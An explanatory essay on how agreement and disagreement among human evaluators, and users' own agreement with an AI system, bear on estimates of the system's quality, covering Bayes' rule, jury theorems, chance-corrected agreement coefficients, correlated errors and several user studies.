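# What agreement and disagreement among human evaluators reveal about an AI system's quality

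## How several verdicts become a belief about an AI system's quality

To find out how well an AI system works, people often ask others to judge its outputs. Contractors mark chatbot answers as acceptable or not, physicians score draft diagnoses, and volunteers pick the better of two answers. Each person judging is an evaluator, and each judgement (a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two outputs) is a verdict. Evaluators make mistakes, so most projects collect several verdicts on each output, usually three to five according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). Those verdicts agree on some outputs and conflict on others, and somebody has to work out what the pattern implies.

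An AI system's quality is the share of a defined set of tasks that it does well by a stated standard. Suppose three evaluators read one of the system's answers, and two approve it and one rejects it. Their verdicts help show whether that answer is good, but they are almost no evidence about the system's quality, since a system that fails half its tasks still produces many good answers. One verdict on each of a thousand answers can give a fairly close estimate of the system's quality, even though the quality of each individual answer remains in doubt.

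Both questions assume that an answer is good or bad regardless of what the evaluators think of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this reliance on facts about correctness as the central philosophical commitment of the mathematics that follows. The assumption is harmless when the answer is a sum or a computer program, but it may not be when the answer is advice to someone in distress.

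### Is this answer good?

Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic for a single answer. In odds form it reads:

odds that the answer is good after a verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the verdict if the answer is good divided by its probability if the answer is bad. Computing it takes two numbers per evaluator: s, the share of good answers the evaluator approves, and f, the share of bad answers the evaluator approves. An approval multiplies the odds that the answer is good by s/f, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f).

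Suppose each of the three evaluators approves 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and the odds that an answer is good start at 1 to 1. Each approval then multiplies the odds by 4, and each rejection divides them by 4. Three approvals give 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%. Two approvals and a rejection give 4 × 4 × ¼, or 4 to 1, which is 80%. A single approval would give the same result, because the rejection cancels one of the two approvals.

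Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the evaluators' verdicts are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true quality of the answer is fixed, one evaluator's error doesn't help predict another's.

*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) proves the general result. If every evaluator is right with the same probability p, on good and bad answers alike, then a vote with a margin of m approvals over rejections has a likelihood ratio of (p/(1 − p)) to the power m. For a given margin, neither the size of the panel nor the proportion who approve affects this ratio. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. Under these assumptions, the second vote is stronger evidence because its margin is 14 rather than 12. Most people will resist this conclusion, with some reason. The formula holds p fixed, but anyone who actually saw a 507–493 vote would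 start to doubt that the jurors were much more accurate than coin flips.

The starting odds of a hypothesis matter too. Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who first worked on the problem, left them out of his formula, and List includes them. With evaluators who are right 75% of the time, a margin of 5 is enough for 99% confidence in a hypothesis that began at even odds, but a hypothesis that began at 1% needs a margin of 9. People who search a good system's outputs for rare failures need a larger margin because a failure in any given output is unlikely to begin with.

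The rule about margins fails when evaluators are not equally good at recognising good and bad answers, and real evaluators seldom are. Suppose lenient evaluators approve 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. An approval from one of them multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 2.25, while a rejection divides them by 6. Starting from even odds, a two-to-one vote in favour leaves odds of 0.84 to 1, so the answer is more likely bad than good even though the majority approved it. With strict evaluators, who approve 60% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, the same vote gives odds of 16 to 1, well above the 6 to 1 from a single strict approval. List proves that, at a fixed margin, a larger panel weakens the case for the answer when evaluators are lenient and strengthens it when they are strict. We therefore can't tell whether a two-to-one approval is evidence for or against an answer until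 we know how the three evaluators tend to err.

### What a majority is worth

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for asking more than one person. It assumes that evaluators choose between two verdicts, one of them correct, that they err independently, and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of evaluators and approaches certainty. Three evaluators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, which is 89.6%. Five reach 94.2%. If each evaluator's probability of being right is instead below one half, adding evaluators makes the majority less likely to be right, and three who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

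The 89.6% is the majority's average accuracy across all answers, whether the three evaluators agree or split. In this illustration, they are unanimous on 52% of answers, and then they are right 98.5% of the time. They split on the other 48%, where the majority is right 80% of the time. A reader who can see that the evaluators split should therefore use 80% instead of 89.6%. A published "majority of three" label doesn't show whether they split, so it is less informative than the three votes.

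Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, evaluators who never speak to one another may still not be independent, because common causes such as the same evidence, the same training or the same noisy room can affect them all. For example, a fluent answer with a plausible but false citation will mislead different careful readers for much the same reason. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, trace the problem to the theorem's assumption that the truth is the only common cause of the votes. Evaluators who work from the same file violate this assumption because the file also influences all their verdicts.

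Within a single kind of output, such as those with a plausible false citation, evaluators' remaining errors may well be independent, but the theorem also assumes that evaluators are right more often than wrong, and there they may not be. Suppose each evaluator is right 95% of the time on three quarters of the outputs and 35% of the time on a deceptive quarter, or 80% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right 81.5% of the time, barely better than one evaluator. As the panel grows, the figure falls toward 75%, worse than one evaluator, because a large majority is almost always wrong on the deceptive outputs. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on jury theorems with dependent voters, likewise warns that correlated errors can reduce the majority's advantage or even reverse it.

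### What each aggregation rule throws away

An aggregation rule turns several verdicts into one result. Majority vote keeps the winning side and discards the margin, so an answer with 64 to 1 odds of being good and an answer with 4 to 1 odds are both recorded as "good". If each evaluator passes 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, as in the illustration used so far, a majority vote among three evaluators passes 89.6% of good answers and 10.4% of bad ones.

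Requiring unanimity passes only 51.2% of good answers and 0.8% of bad ones. A pass is therefore strong evidence that an answer is good, while a failure is weak evidence that it is bad. A failure only roughly halves the odds that the answer is good, because the rule treats a single rejection the same as three. The rule makes sense where accepting a bad answer does far more harm than rejecting a good one.

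The average of three pass-or-fail verdicts still shows how many evaluators chose each, and the average of three scores reflects how strongly people felt. But averaging hides the spread. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as 1, 3 and 5, although the evaluators disagreed in the second case. Averaging also treats a 3 from a harsh evaluator as equal to a 3 from a generous one.

Weighted voting gives more accurate evaluators more influence. For independent evaluators who err equally often on good and bad answers, the best weight is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the evaluator's probability of being right. This is Bayes' rule again, with the multiplication turned into addition. Suppose one evaluator is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time. The first evaluator's verdict carries odds of 19 to 1, while the other two together carry 5.4 to 1, so the first verdict should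 stand even if both others disagree. An equal vote among the three is right 88.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the best evaluator alone. Weighting requires knowing the error rates, either from an answer key (reference labels treated as correct) or from statistical methods that estimate them from the verdicts alone, and wrong weights can do more harm than equal ones.

Pandita and colleagues measured how many more ratings an evaluation needs when it discards disagreement among raters. They used DICES, a 2023 dataset in which 123 people all labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. By resampling those ratings, they simulated one model that matched the raters and another with 30% of its responses randomly perturbed, then tested how many ratings it took to tell the two apart. The smallest number that worked was 5,000 when they reduced each conversation to its most common label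 and computed accuracy, but 1,000 were enough when they compared the whole distribution of labels.

### How good is the system?

For the system as a whole, let q be its quality. Evaluators approve a share s of the good answers and a share f of the bad ones, so

observed approval rate = q·s + (1 − q)·f

The term q·s is the good answers that evaluators approve, and (1 − q)·f is the bad answers that slip past them. Solving for q gives

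q = (observed approval rate − f) / (s − f)

With the illustrative values s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, an observed approval rate of 68% means q = (0.68 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 80%. Someone who took 68% as the value of q would underrate the system by 12 percentage points.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it since to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges, which are AI models that evaluate outputs in place of people. They also show that the raw approval rate overstates the quality of weak systems and understates that of strong ones, with the crossing point at f/(f + 1 − s). In their example, an AI judge that approves 90% of correct answers (s) and 30% of incorrect ones (f) overrates every system below 75% accuracy and underrates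 every system above it. Evaluator error also shrinks the measured gap between systems. With the illustrative rates of 80% and 20%, systems with 90% and 70% quality get approval rates of 74% and 62%, so a real gap of 20 points appears as 12.

The correction matters a great deal for rare events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. The study used an AI judge to compare tens of thousands of pairs, after checking it against 164 pairs that people had labelled. The judge correctly identified 87.1% of true matches and 96.8% of non-matches. The corrected overlap between two human reviewers is about 3%. Putting that figure back into the equation gives a raw rate of nearly 6%, with about half of the apparent matches false.

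The formula divides by s − f, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when that difference is small. If evaluators approve 55% of good answers and 45% of bad ones, a one-point change in the approval rate moves the estimate of q by ten points. The error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose that s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 come from trials on 100 good and 100 bad answers. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 91% around the corrected estimate of 80%, even if the evaluators go on to judge an unlimited number of tasks.

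Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth. When the human labels themselves need correcting, s and f have to come from somewhere else, such as problems with known solutions or errors planted on purpose. Adding more tasks doesn't correct the evaluators' habits, because three lenient evaluators are as lenient on the thousandth answer as on the first. Pandita and colleagues found that analysts who ignore this become overconfident. With 5,000 DICES ratings, their comparison of the two simulated models had a p-value of 0.019 when each conversation had newly drawn raters, and 0.045 when the same raters carried over from one conversation to the next.

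### What agreement coefficients measure

Studies usually report inter-rater reliability, meaning how far evaluators' verdicts on the same outputs agree. The raw percentage of agreement is a poor measure when one verdict is much more common than the others. Artstein gives the example of two people who search a text of over 19,000 words and symbols for a rare kind of passage and each mark 200, with none in common. They agree on 98% of the text because both left most of it unmarked, but they agree on none of the passages they marked.

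Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement Po with the agreement Pe that would arise by chance if each evaluator kept the same overall approval rate but scattered the approvals at random:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Artstein's two searchers score about −0.01. Correcting for chance can produce a low score even when raters agree often, as Kim and colleagues found when pairs of scientists judged the same 908 criticisms from reviews of scientific papers. The scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, with a kappa of 0.28. They agreed more often, 88.0% of the time, on whether it had enough evidence behind it (a question they reached for 583 of the criticisms), but kappa was lower, at 0.12. Most of the verdicts were favourable, so chance agreement was already about 80% and 86%, which left little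 room for agreement above chance. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.82 and 0.86 for the same verdicts. By the customary labels, agreement about evidence was "slight" according to kappa and "almost perfect" according to AC1.

Kappa can therefore fall because the AI system got better. If two independent evaluators are each right 90% of the time, kappa is 0.64 when half the outputs are good and 0.25 when 95% are good, even though the evaluators are equally accurate in both cases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a study of this paradox, finds that the effect begins once one category exceeds about 60% of cases.

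For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between outputs rather than from differences between evaluators and noise. The ICC is higher for an average of several evaluators than for a single evaluator, so a single-evaluator value of 0.5 becomes 0.75 for the mean of three. Researchers can also choose whether the ICC measures consistency (whether evaluators rank outputs alike) or absolute agreement (whether they give the same scores). If one evaluator gives three answers 3, 5 and 7 and another gives them 1, 3 and 5, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a gap between them suggests that some evaluators are systematically harsher.

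Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Do/De

where Do is the observed disagreement among verdicts on the same output and De is the disagreement expected by chance, estimated from all the verdicts pooled together. It works for categories as well as scores, and for any number of evaluators. For numerical scores disagreement is usually the squared difference, and the six ratings above then give an alpha of 0.55. A negative alpha means that evaluators disagree more than chance would produce.

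None of these coefficients measures accuracy, since evaluators can agree because they are skilled or because they make the same mistakes. If two independent evaluators choose between two verdicts and are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of outputs. They would agree just as often if each were wrong 90% of the time. If they were each right 90% of the time but shared every mistake, they would always agree, yet their joint verdict would be no more accurate than either one alone.

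### When evaluators err together

Correlated errors are mistakes that evaluators make on the same outputs more often than they would by chance. When the three illustrative evaluators share one judgement on 30% of answers, as if a single person had voted three times, and judge the rest independently, they all approve a good answer with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8³, about 0.60. They all approve a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2³, about 0.066. By Bayes' rule, three approvals then multiply the odds that an answer is good by about 9, compared with 64 if all their judgements were independent. Nearly all of the drop comes from bad answers, whose chance of unanimous approval rises from 0.8% to 6.6%.

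Statisticians have a standard way to express such losses. The average of n independent verdicts has 1/n of the variance of one verdict. If every pair of evaluators has correlation ρ once the true quality is fixed, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the panel is as precise as an independent panel of size

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of evaluators. In the illustration, ρ is 0.3, so three evaluators count as about 1.9 independent ones. Adding more evaluators never raises the number above 1/ρ, which here is about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed in a more general model that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine AI judges and got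 2.2.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, so it is a mistake to use it to count likelihood ratios. Raising 4 to the power 1.9 gives about 13 to 1 for three approvals, but the true figure in the illustration is 9 to 1. No single conversion can work, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose the evaluators never share a judgement, but some answers are harder to judge than others, so the chance of approval varies from answer to answer. If that chance follows a beta distribution with the same averages and the same ρ of 0.3, three approvals are worth about 12 to 1. A two-to-one split is worth only 2 to 1 in this case, but 4 to 1 under the shared-judgement arrangement, because evaluators who split cannot have shared a judgement.

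Intuition is least accurate about how often evaluators are all wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their verdicts are independent, all 14 are wrong together on about one item in 20 million. This rises to one item in 2,000 when the hidden scores that drive their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, and to about one in 67 when the correlation is 0.5.

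Unanimous approval from a larger group can be weaker evidence than unanimous approval from a smaller one. In the shared-judgement illustration, three approvals are 9-to-1 evidence that an answer is good, while ten are only about 5-to-1 evidence. If ten people judge separately and each approves 80% of good answers, all ten will approve the same good answer only 11% of the time. So when all ten approve, the most likely explanation is that they shared one judgement, and one judgement is only 4-to-1 evidence.

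## Judging an AI system by how often it agrees with you

Anyone who uses an AI system for a while forms a belief about how often it is right. If someone marks the system's answers, the user can count the correct ones. Without marks, the easiest thing to count is how often the system agrees with the user. Experiments have found that people tend to learn a system's accuracy slowly when they see marks, and that they can become sure of a badly wrong figure when they don't.

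### Learning from marked answers

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with what looked like a single AI assistant. Participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten items of each kind, in varying order. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions. On each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer beside the AI's and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next item right.

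How far a belief ought to move depends on how firmly the person held it. Before each task, the researchers therefore asked participants what they would believe if the AI got its next item right, and what they would believe if it got it wrong. They fitted the replies to a standard model in which a belief works like a tally of imagined past successes and failures. Each new item then changes the belief by

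(outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n₀ is the number of imagined past items, and t is the number of real items seen so far, including the new one. For example, someone who starts at 60%, and expects to go up to 64% or down to 54%, has an n₀ of 9. The AI's first mistake should lower that person's belief by 0.6/10, or six points.

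People updated in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. A regression of the actual changes on the prescribed ones gave a slope of 0.52, where 1 would be full updating. This estimate uses 3,430 of the 7,200 updates because many participants' hypothetical replies failed the strictest consistency checks. Looser checks gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49. The prescribed changes were based largely on participants' own forecasts of how they would react, so participants responded less to the evidence than they had said they would.

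Suppose the person who starts at 60% sees the AI get three grammar items out of ten right. Full updating would lower the belief to 44%, while moving half as far would leave it at 52%. Slow updating also preserves disagreement. If two people with the same n₀ of 9 start 20 percentage points apart and watch the same ten answers, they end up 9.5 points apart with full updating and nearly 15 points apart if they move half as far. People with more general trust in automation did start with higher beliefs, by about eight percentage points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

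In August 2026, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that "half as far" describes few individual updates. After 67.3% of items, the stated belief did not change. Among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.949, close to full updating. The overall average of about 0.49 combines these two groups.

The higher slope covers only reports selected because they changed, so it doesn't show that people are nearly perfect Bayesians whenever they update. The researchers treat it as a description of the data rather than a measure of learning. People who report the same number may still have updated their beliefs. By the tenth item, a correct answer should raise the 60% belief in the example by only two points, and some people won't move a slider for so small a change.

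Rounding probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Some participants never changed their stated belief across the 30 items, although the feedback they saw was as surprising, given their beliefs, as everyone else's. They stayed about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy throughout each task, while the others began about equally far off and finished within 21 points on average. An evaluator who has rated a system at 70% for a month may therefore have tested that figure repeatedly or may never have revisited a first impression.

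Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with a belief ten points higher began the next with a belief about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants believed they were dealing with one system, and good work on one task is some evidence of general ability. Whether three points in ten is too much depends on how closely the system's abilities are related.

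People seem to assume that how often an AI system agrees with them is very closely related to how good it is. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of another player, either a person or an AI system. The third of participants who never saw the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set and another person to beat them by 0.8.

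The other participants saw the true scores after every set, but they still expected the AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more correlated than a person's. When a weak AI did worse than they expected in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where they had already been underestimating it.

Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias because the AI's scores were as uneven across topics as the human players'. But they created that unevenness by choosing language models separately for each topic to match the people's scores. A single model might have had more even abilities, so the expectation may be more reasonable than the experiment suggests. It would still mislead people about a system as uneven as the scripted one in the 2026 study, where success with pictures was a poor predictor of success with grammar.

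### Rating an adviser without an answer key

Many users of an AI system rarely find out which of its answers were right. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) proposed that even without feedback, people can judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them and how confident they feel in their own answer. If you are certain of your answer, you can be equally certain that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, but if you were guessing, the disagreement is only weak evidence against the adviser.

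In Pescetelli and Yeung's model, someone who is 80% confident in an answer assumes that an adviser who agrees has an 80% chance of being right and one who disagrees has a 20% chance. The person then raises or lowers their trust in the adviser based on that estimate. They compared this with a simpler model that ignores confidence and counts every agreement as a correct answer and every disagreement as an error.

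Their experiments used human-sounding advisers and a simple visual task, which let the researchers control when an adviser was right. Two boxes of dots appeared for 160 milliseconds, and participants said which box held more dots and how sure they were. They then heard a recorded opinion from one of several fictional advisers and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time without advice. About half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

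In the first experiment, 46 people received advice from advisers who were right either 80% or 60% of the time and whose errors were independent of the participants' own. Even without feedback, the more accurate advisers had more influence on participants' answers. Participants also reported more trust in the more accurate advisers, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found no reliable difference between people with and without feedback, although groups of 23 are too small to rule out a modest one.

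In the second experiment, the researchers separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant on 60% of items, because she usually disagreed when the participant was wrong. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed on 80% of items, because she repeated most of the participant's mistakes. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement, and accuracy had no detectable effect.

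The second of these advisers agreed with 79% of participants' correct answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so her agreement should have made them slightly less confident. When participants received feedback, advisers' accuracy affected their trust most, but they still gave extra trust to advisers who agreed with them.

Even without feedback, accurate advisers influenced participants' answers somewhat more than inaccurate ones who agreed equally often. The confidence-based model predicts this because people are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so they count disagreement with those answers less heavily against the adviser.

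Relying on confidence has its own drawback, as the third experiment showed. All the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but on different items. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when they were already confident. With feedback, they rated her lowest and preferred an adviser who tended to support correct answers they had been unsure about. That adviser was more useful because reassurance helps most when someone might otherwise abandon a correct answer.

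### What agreement implies on yes-or-no tasks

Counting agreements is a sound method under the right conditions. Let a be the share of yes-or-no tasks that the AI system gets right, and h the share that the person gets right. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate is

A = a·h + (1 − a)(1 − h)

and solving for the system's accuracy gives

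a = (A − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

This is Rogan and Gladen's correction again. The person agrees with a share h of the system's right answers and a share 1 − h of its wrong ones.

Suppose the person and the system are each right on 80% of tasks. They are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and the formula correctly gives the system's accuracy as 80%. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that a person who skips the correction can never discover that an adviser is better than they are, because even a perfect system would agree with this person on only 80% of tasks.

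The formula is also a reason to give more weight to answers you are sure of. Suppose the same person is sure of half their answers and gets 95% of those right, but only 65% of the others. The formula divides by 0.9 for the first half and by 0.3 for the second. If chance raises the agreement rate by three points, the estimate of the system's accuracy rises by about three points when it is based on the sure answers and by ten when it is based on the unsure ones.

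Now let the errors overlap more or less than chance would produce, while the person and the system both stay at 80%.

| Tasks on which both are wrong | Agreement rate | System's accuracy according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 67% |
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 100% |

When both are wrong on 10% of tasks, the system looks perfect. Each extra percentage point of shared error adds two points to the agreement rate, because the share of tasks on which both are right also rises by one point. When h is 80%, the formula converts those two points into 3.3 points of apparent accuracy.

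The system that shares none of the person's errors looks worst, although it would be the most useful to them because it is right on every task they get wrong. Giving more weight to the person's confident answers improves the estimate if the shared errors fall on answers the person was unsure of, but makes it worse if they fall on answers the person was sure of.

Without the assumption of independence, the same agreement rate is consistent with a wide range of accuracies. If we know only that the person is right on 80% of tasks and agrees with the system on 80%, the system's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. It is 100% if the person is wrong on every task where they disagree, and 60% if the person is right on all of those tasks, because the system then makes those mistakes as well as all of the person's. Adding more tasks won't narrow that range unless somebody finds out which answers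 were right.

### Systems that make human mistakes

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested whether people prefer advice from a computer that makes mistakes on the same cases as people do. They took 50 cases from each of three datasets. Participants judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit a new crime within two years, and whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again. First, 305 people judged the cases without advice, which showed the researchers which cases people tend to get wrong.

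The researchers then built artificial decision aids by taking the true answers and reversing some of them. "Human-like" aids were wrong on the cases that most often fooled people, "anti-human-like" aids were wrong on the cases people found easiest, and a third kind was wrong on random cases. In each comparison, all three were equally accurate, either matching a human majority vote (60% to 76%, depending on the dataset) or reaching 84%.

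In the main experiment, another 596 people answered each case, saw the aid's answer and then gave a final answer. For the first 25 cases, they learned immediately whether they and the aid had been right. For the next 25, they got no immediate feedback but earned money for correct answers.

On average, participants estimated that the human-like aids were roughly 74% accurate, the random aids 72%, and the anti-human-like aids 68%. The estimates for the human-like and random aids did not differ significantly, so most of the gap of about six points between the highest and lowest estimates came from people marking down the anti-human-like aids.

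Six points is small compared with the difference in agreement. Before seeing any advice, participants had given the same answer as the human-like aids 74% of the time, compared with 43% for the anti-human-like aids. People judging by agreement alone would have seen a much larger gap in quality. The feedback in the first half probably explains much of this discrepancy, so the experiment measures how much of the effect remains after people have seen marked answers.

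The effect on behaviour was larger. When an aid disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 43% of the time if it was human-like and 26% of the time if it was anti-human-like. Their accuracy still improved slightly more with the anti-human-like aids, which disagreed with them far more often, but participants also missed more of the possible benefit from those aids.

The low ratings of anti-human-like aids have at least two possible explanations. People may mark down an aid for disagreeing with them or for making absurd mistakes, such as taking a plainly middle-aged face for a teenager's. A later experiment with an AI tool that draws diagrams bears on the second explanation, because participants gave no answers of their own for the tool to disagree with. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577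 people ten attempts by the tool, with one, three or five failures. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected difficulty to have a clear effect, because in two earlier experiments people thought less of a system's accuracy after it failed on tasks labelled easy.

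The result is some evidence against the idea that people punish absurd mistakes, but the study was designed to detect differences of about five cents and could have missed smaller ones. Failures on easy diagrams did lower participants' general expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones. Failing to draw a diagram with three boxes may also look less absurd than misjudging an obvious face.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used language models to create a situation in which agreement gives people no basis for judging an adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. Unknown to them, the researchers had instructed a helpful adviser to argue for the correct answer in the first four conversations, and an unhelpful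 one to argue for the wrong answer.

Both advisers agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. The researchers had also chosen four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The participant therefore could not tell a good adviser from a bad one by how often it agreed with them or by how confident they had been.

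When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, helpful advisers went on to persuade them 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants showed no sign of having noticed which advisers were helpful, even though they had read the advisers' arguments and could question them.

These advisers were instructed to be persuasive, which makes the test harder than ordinary use, and four conversations are not many. Even feedback had a limited effect, since in the first experiment an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants on a fifth question that they had been unsure about.

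### Different blind spots, different beliefs

People who judge a system by how often it agrees with them can disagree about it indefinitely, even if they are equally competent and watch it do the same work. Suppose two evaluators and a system are each right on 80% of yes-or-no tasks. The first evaluator shares half of the system's mistakes and the second shares none. After 1,000 tasks, the first has agreed with the system about 800 times and the second about 600 times.

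If both evaluators apply the formula correctly, the first estimates the system's accuracy at 100%, with a margin of error of four points, and the second at 67%, with a margin of five. Neither range includes the true figure. More tasks will make both evaluators more confident in their estimates but won't bring the estimates closer together.

Pescetelli and Yeung found a similar pattern in computer simulations. They created two groups of equally accurate agents that leaned towards opposite answers, and had the agents rate one another by agreement. Without feedback, agents came to trust their own group more than the other, especially when the evidence on each question was weak. The gap in trust shrank as feedback became more frequent. In some runs where agents also chose advisers they already trusted, the two groups' leanings grew more extreme, an effect of social influence as well as agreement.

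A short answer key would be enough for the two evaluators. If somebody checked 100 randomly chosen answers from the system, about 80 would be right, with a margin of error of about eight points. That would rule out accuracy rates of both 67% and 100%, which another thousand tasks without checked answers could not do.

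## What changes when evaluators see one another's verdicts

Many evaluators see a colleague's label in the spreadsheet before entering their own, or discuss a hard case before anyone writes down a score. Seeing another verdict can help an evaluator notice a mistake, but it can also lead them to repeat the colleague's mistake. When that happens, the two matching verdicts provide little more evidence than the first alone.

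### A second opinion beside the AI's answer

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied people who received an AI's advice and then a second opinion. In three preregistered experiments, crowd workers read 20 film reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative. Beside each review they saw an AI model's prediction, which was right for 15 of the 20. The correct answer was based on the reviewer's star rating.

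The first experiment had 428 participants. One group saw only the AI's prediction. Three other groups also saw the verdict of a peer, a real worker who had judged the reviews earlier without the AI's help. The researchers chose peers who agreed with the AI on 77% of the reviews for one group, 51% for another and 30% for the third.

The study measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong predictions that participants accepted, and under-reliance as the share of its correct predictions that they rejected. All three groups with peers over-relied less than the control group and under-relied more, especially when the peers often disagreed with the AI. In the group whose peers agreed with the AI most, over-reliance was 12 percentage points lower than in the control group and under-reliance was 6 points higher.

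Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the reviews, so a 12-point gain on those adds 3 points to overall accuracy, while a 6-point loss on the other three quarters subtracts 4.5. If both effects stayed the same size with a different AI, second opinions would raise accuracy only if that AI was right less than about two thirds of the time.

Some of the peers were also poor advisers. On a yes-or-no task, if an AI is right on 75% of items, a peer who agrees with it on 30% can be right on at most 55%. Participants knew only that the opinion came from another worker.

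People reacted to disagreement much more than to agreement. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a typical participant judging a typical review had an 87% chance of following a correct prediction without a second opinion, and a 67% chance when a peer from the high-agreement group disagreed. For a wrong prediction, the chance fell from 79% to 55%. When the peer agreed with the AI, reliance did not rise. This is odd, because if a peer's disagreement is evidence against the AI's answer, the same peer's agreement must be evidence for it. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the rate of agreement to gauge the AI's general accuracy. If so, a few disagreements would make them doubt every prediction, including those the peer supported.

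The second experiment had 516 new participants, and the researchers told some of them that the peers' verdicts came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and two of those groups were significantly less accurate than people who saw none.

The third experiment, with 336 people, replaced the automatic second opinion with a button for requesting one. People with the button still under-relied on the AI more than people without it, and their over-reliance was no longer significantly lower. Only about a third of them ever clicked the button, so Lu and colleagues matched the 31 people who had requested a high-agreement peer's opinion at least once with similar people from the control group. Those who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 61% in the control group, and their under-reliance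 was not significantly higher.

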